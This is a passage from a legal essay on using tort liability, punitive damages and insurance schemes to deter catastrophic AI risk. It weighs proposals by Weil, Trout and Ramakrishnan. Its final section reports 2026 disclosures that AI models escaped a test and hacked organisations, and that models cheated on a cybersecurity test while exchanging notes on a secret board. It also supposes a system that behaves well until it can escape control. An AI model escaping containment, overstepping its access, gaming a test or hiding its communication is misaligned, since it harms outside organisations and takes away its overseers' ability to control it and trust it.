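Even if the Constitution allowed the award, it would be hard to explain why the 100 trial participants should receive it. Weinrib's test requires the plaintiff to win for the same reason the defendant loses. The danger to 8 billion other people is a reason to make the company pay damages, but not a reason for the participants to receive them.

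Civil recourse theory can more easily accept punitive damages, because it doesn't limit redress to compensation. Someone a company has treated with contempt could perhaps demand more than her losses. But a participant who collects damages for the risk to everyone relies on a wrong to other people, much as Palsgraf did in Cardozo's view. Goldberg and Zipursky would also deny that the company has completed a wrong against them.

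McCarthy would say it has wronged them, but under his theory each person should get $10 for the risk, and a trial participant has no claim to anyone else's $10.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. That would reduce the plaintiff's windfall, but it would also make the payment look more like a fine that requires a private lawsuit. Weil can accept this because his main aim is deterrence. The injury matters to him because it gives the jury evidence of how dangerous the system was, at a time when the company can still pay. If a safety inspection could provide equally good evidence, his argument would not require an injury.

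### Disasters that come without warning

Weil concedes that his scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, he calculates, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss. Insurance policies stop at around $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths at $10 million each.

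Extinction would cost $80 quadrillion on the same figures, so the scheme would need 8 million near misses for each extinction. Weil's original paper assumed that companies could insure losses of up to $1 trillion, which would reduce the number to 80,000. Either number seems high for the danger that worries him most. He points out that a system more astute than the one in the clinical trial might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, and so would give no warning. If near misses are rare, he would consider requiring a regulator's approval before release, as with new medicines.

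Weil also accepts that developers might move to countries with weaker rules and that the threat of damages would do little to restrain a government that took over AI development.

### Juries, experts and regulators

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, shares Weil's aim but doubts his method. Besides the constitutional problem, he thinks injuries closely linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, and the awards would give developers little information about what to fix. In his view, developers might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

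He would have the government insure against AI disasters and charge developers a fee each time they train a large model. The fee would depend on the risk, which experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey. To encourage honest answers, he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 5% of the group to put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and 15% actually do, those 15% earn a bonus. The fees would help pay for safety research.

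Trout's scheme charges for risk without waiting for an injury, and it doesn't treat the money as owed to a victim. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work, because nobody can measure the danger a company's decisions add the way they can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide. But a jury would have to estimate the same danger. Weil answers, as he does about regulators, that a jury has at least seen how a system failed. He adds that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction.

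That last point is too optimistic for very large awards. Suppose the right sum is $80 billion, but one jury awards $8 billion and another awards $800 billion. A company worth $400 billion would pay the first award in full but could pay only half of the second. So even if awards were right on average, the average payment would be too low.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see tort law as a gap-filler, worry that courts would adapt too slowly and that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that a legislature could announce the rules in advance and subsidise useful AI separately. In his later article, Ramakrishnan answers that even a generous general subsidy would not solve the problem, because a developer that must pay for every misuse of its model's code would still have a reason to block useful code.

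Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can make a developer less careful about the worst disasters. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence liability does, because a careful developer might escape it. This is a good argument against strict liability on its own. Weil's punitive damages would give the developer a reason to choose the safer release, because after a near miss a jury could award $10 billion for that release and $50 billion for the other. But this again requires a near miss to happen first.

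### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026), and OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached another (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI's staff also failed for weeks to notice that models taking a cybersecurity test were cheating and swapping notes on a secret message board.

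The organisations that the models hacked are the obvious plaintiffs. Their losses would probably include the cost of finding out what happened and securing their systems, but their claims would be uncertain under current American law. Negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, as Patricia Lowe found. Interfering with someone else's computer may be trespass, but California's highest court held in 2003 that the intrusion must damage the computer or impair how it works. Trespass and the federal law against hacking also require intent, and a company can argue that it never intended its models to leave the test.

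Weil's Rhode Island bill would make intention easier to prove, because it lets a court presume that an AI system had the state of mind a judge or jury would infer if a human had done the same thing. Ramakrishnan would still require negligence, but would let victims recover financial losses when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the misbehaviour itself. Either reform would give the hacked organisations a much better case, but people whom the same models endangered without injuring would still have no case.

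If one of the organisations won, the jury would have to ask, under Weil's formula, how likely the models were to have caused a catastrophe. The break-ins seem to fit his condition about precautions fairly well, since a more secure test environment might prevent both a small intrusion and a disastrous one. The probability would still be very hard to estimate, and most of the evidence about it would be in the company's records.

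Ramakrishnan thinks that liability already discourages developers from looking for dangers, because what they find can become evidence against them. An $80 billion award would make this problem much worse. The public learned about the break-ins because the companies disclosed them, and a company that expected to lose $80 billion by disclosing them might well have kept quiet. Weil's rule about precautions gives companies less reason to prevent small accidents alone, but it doesn't stop them from hiding those accidents. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating the risks properly.
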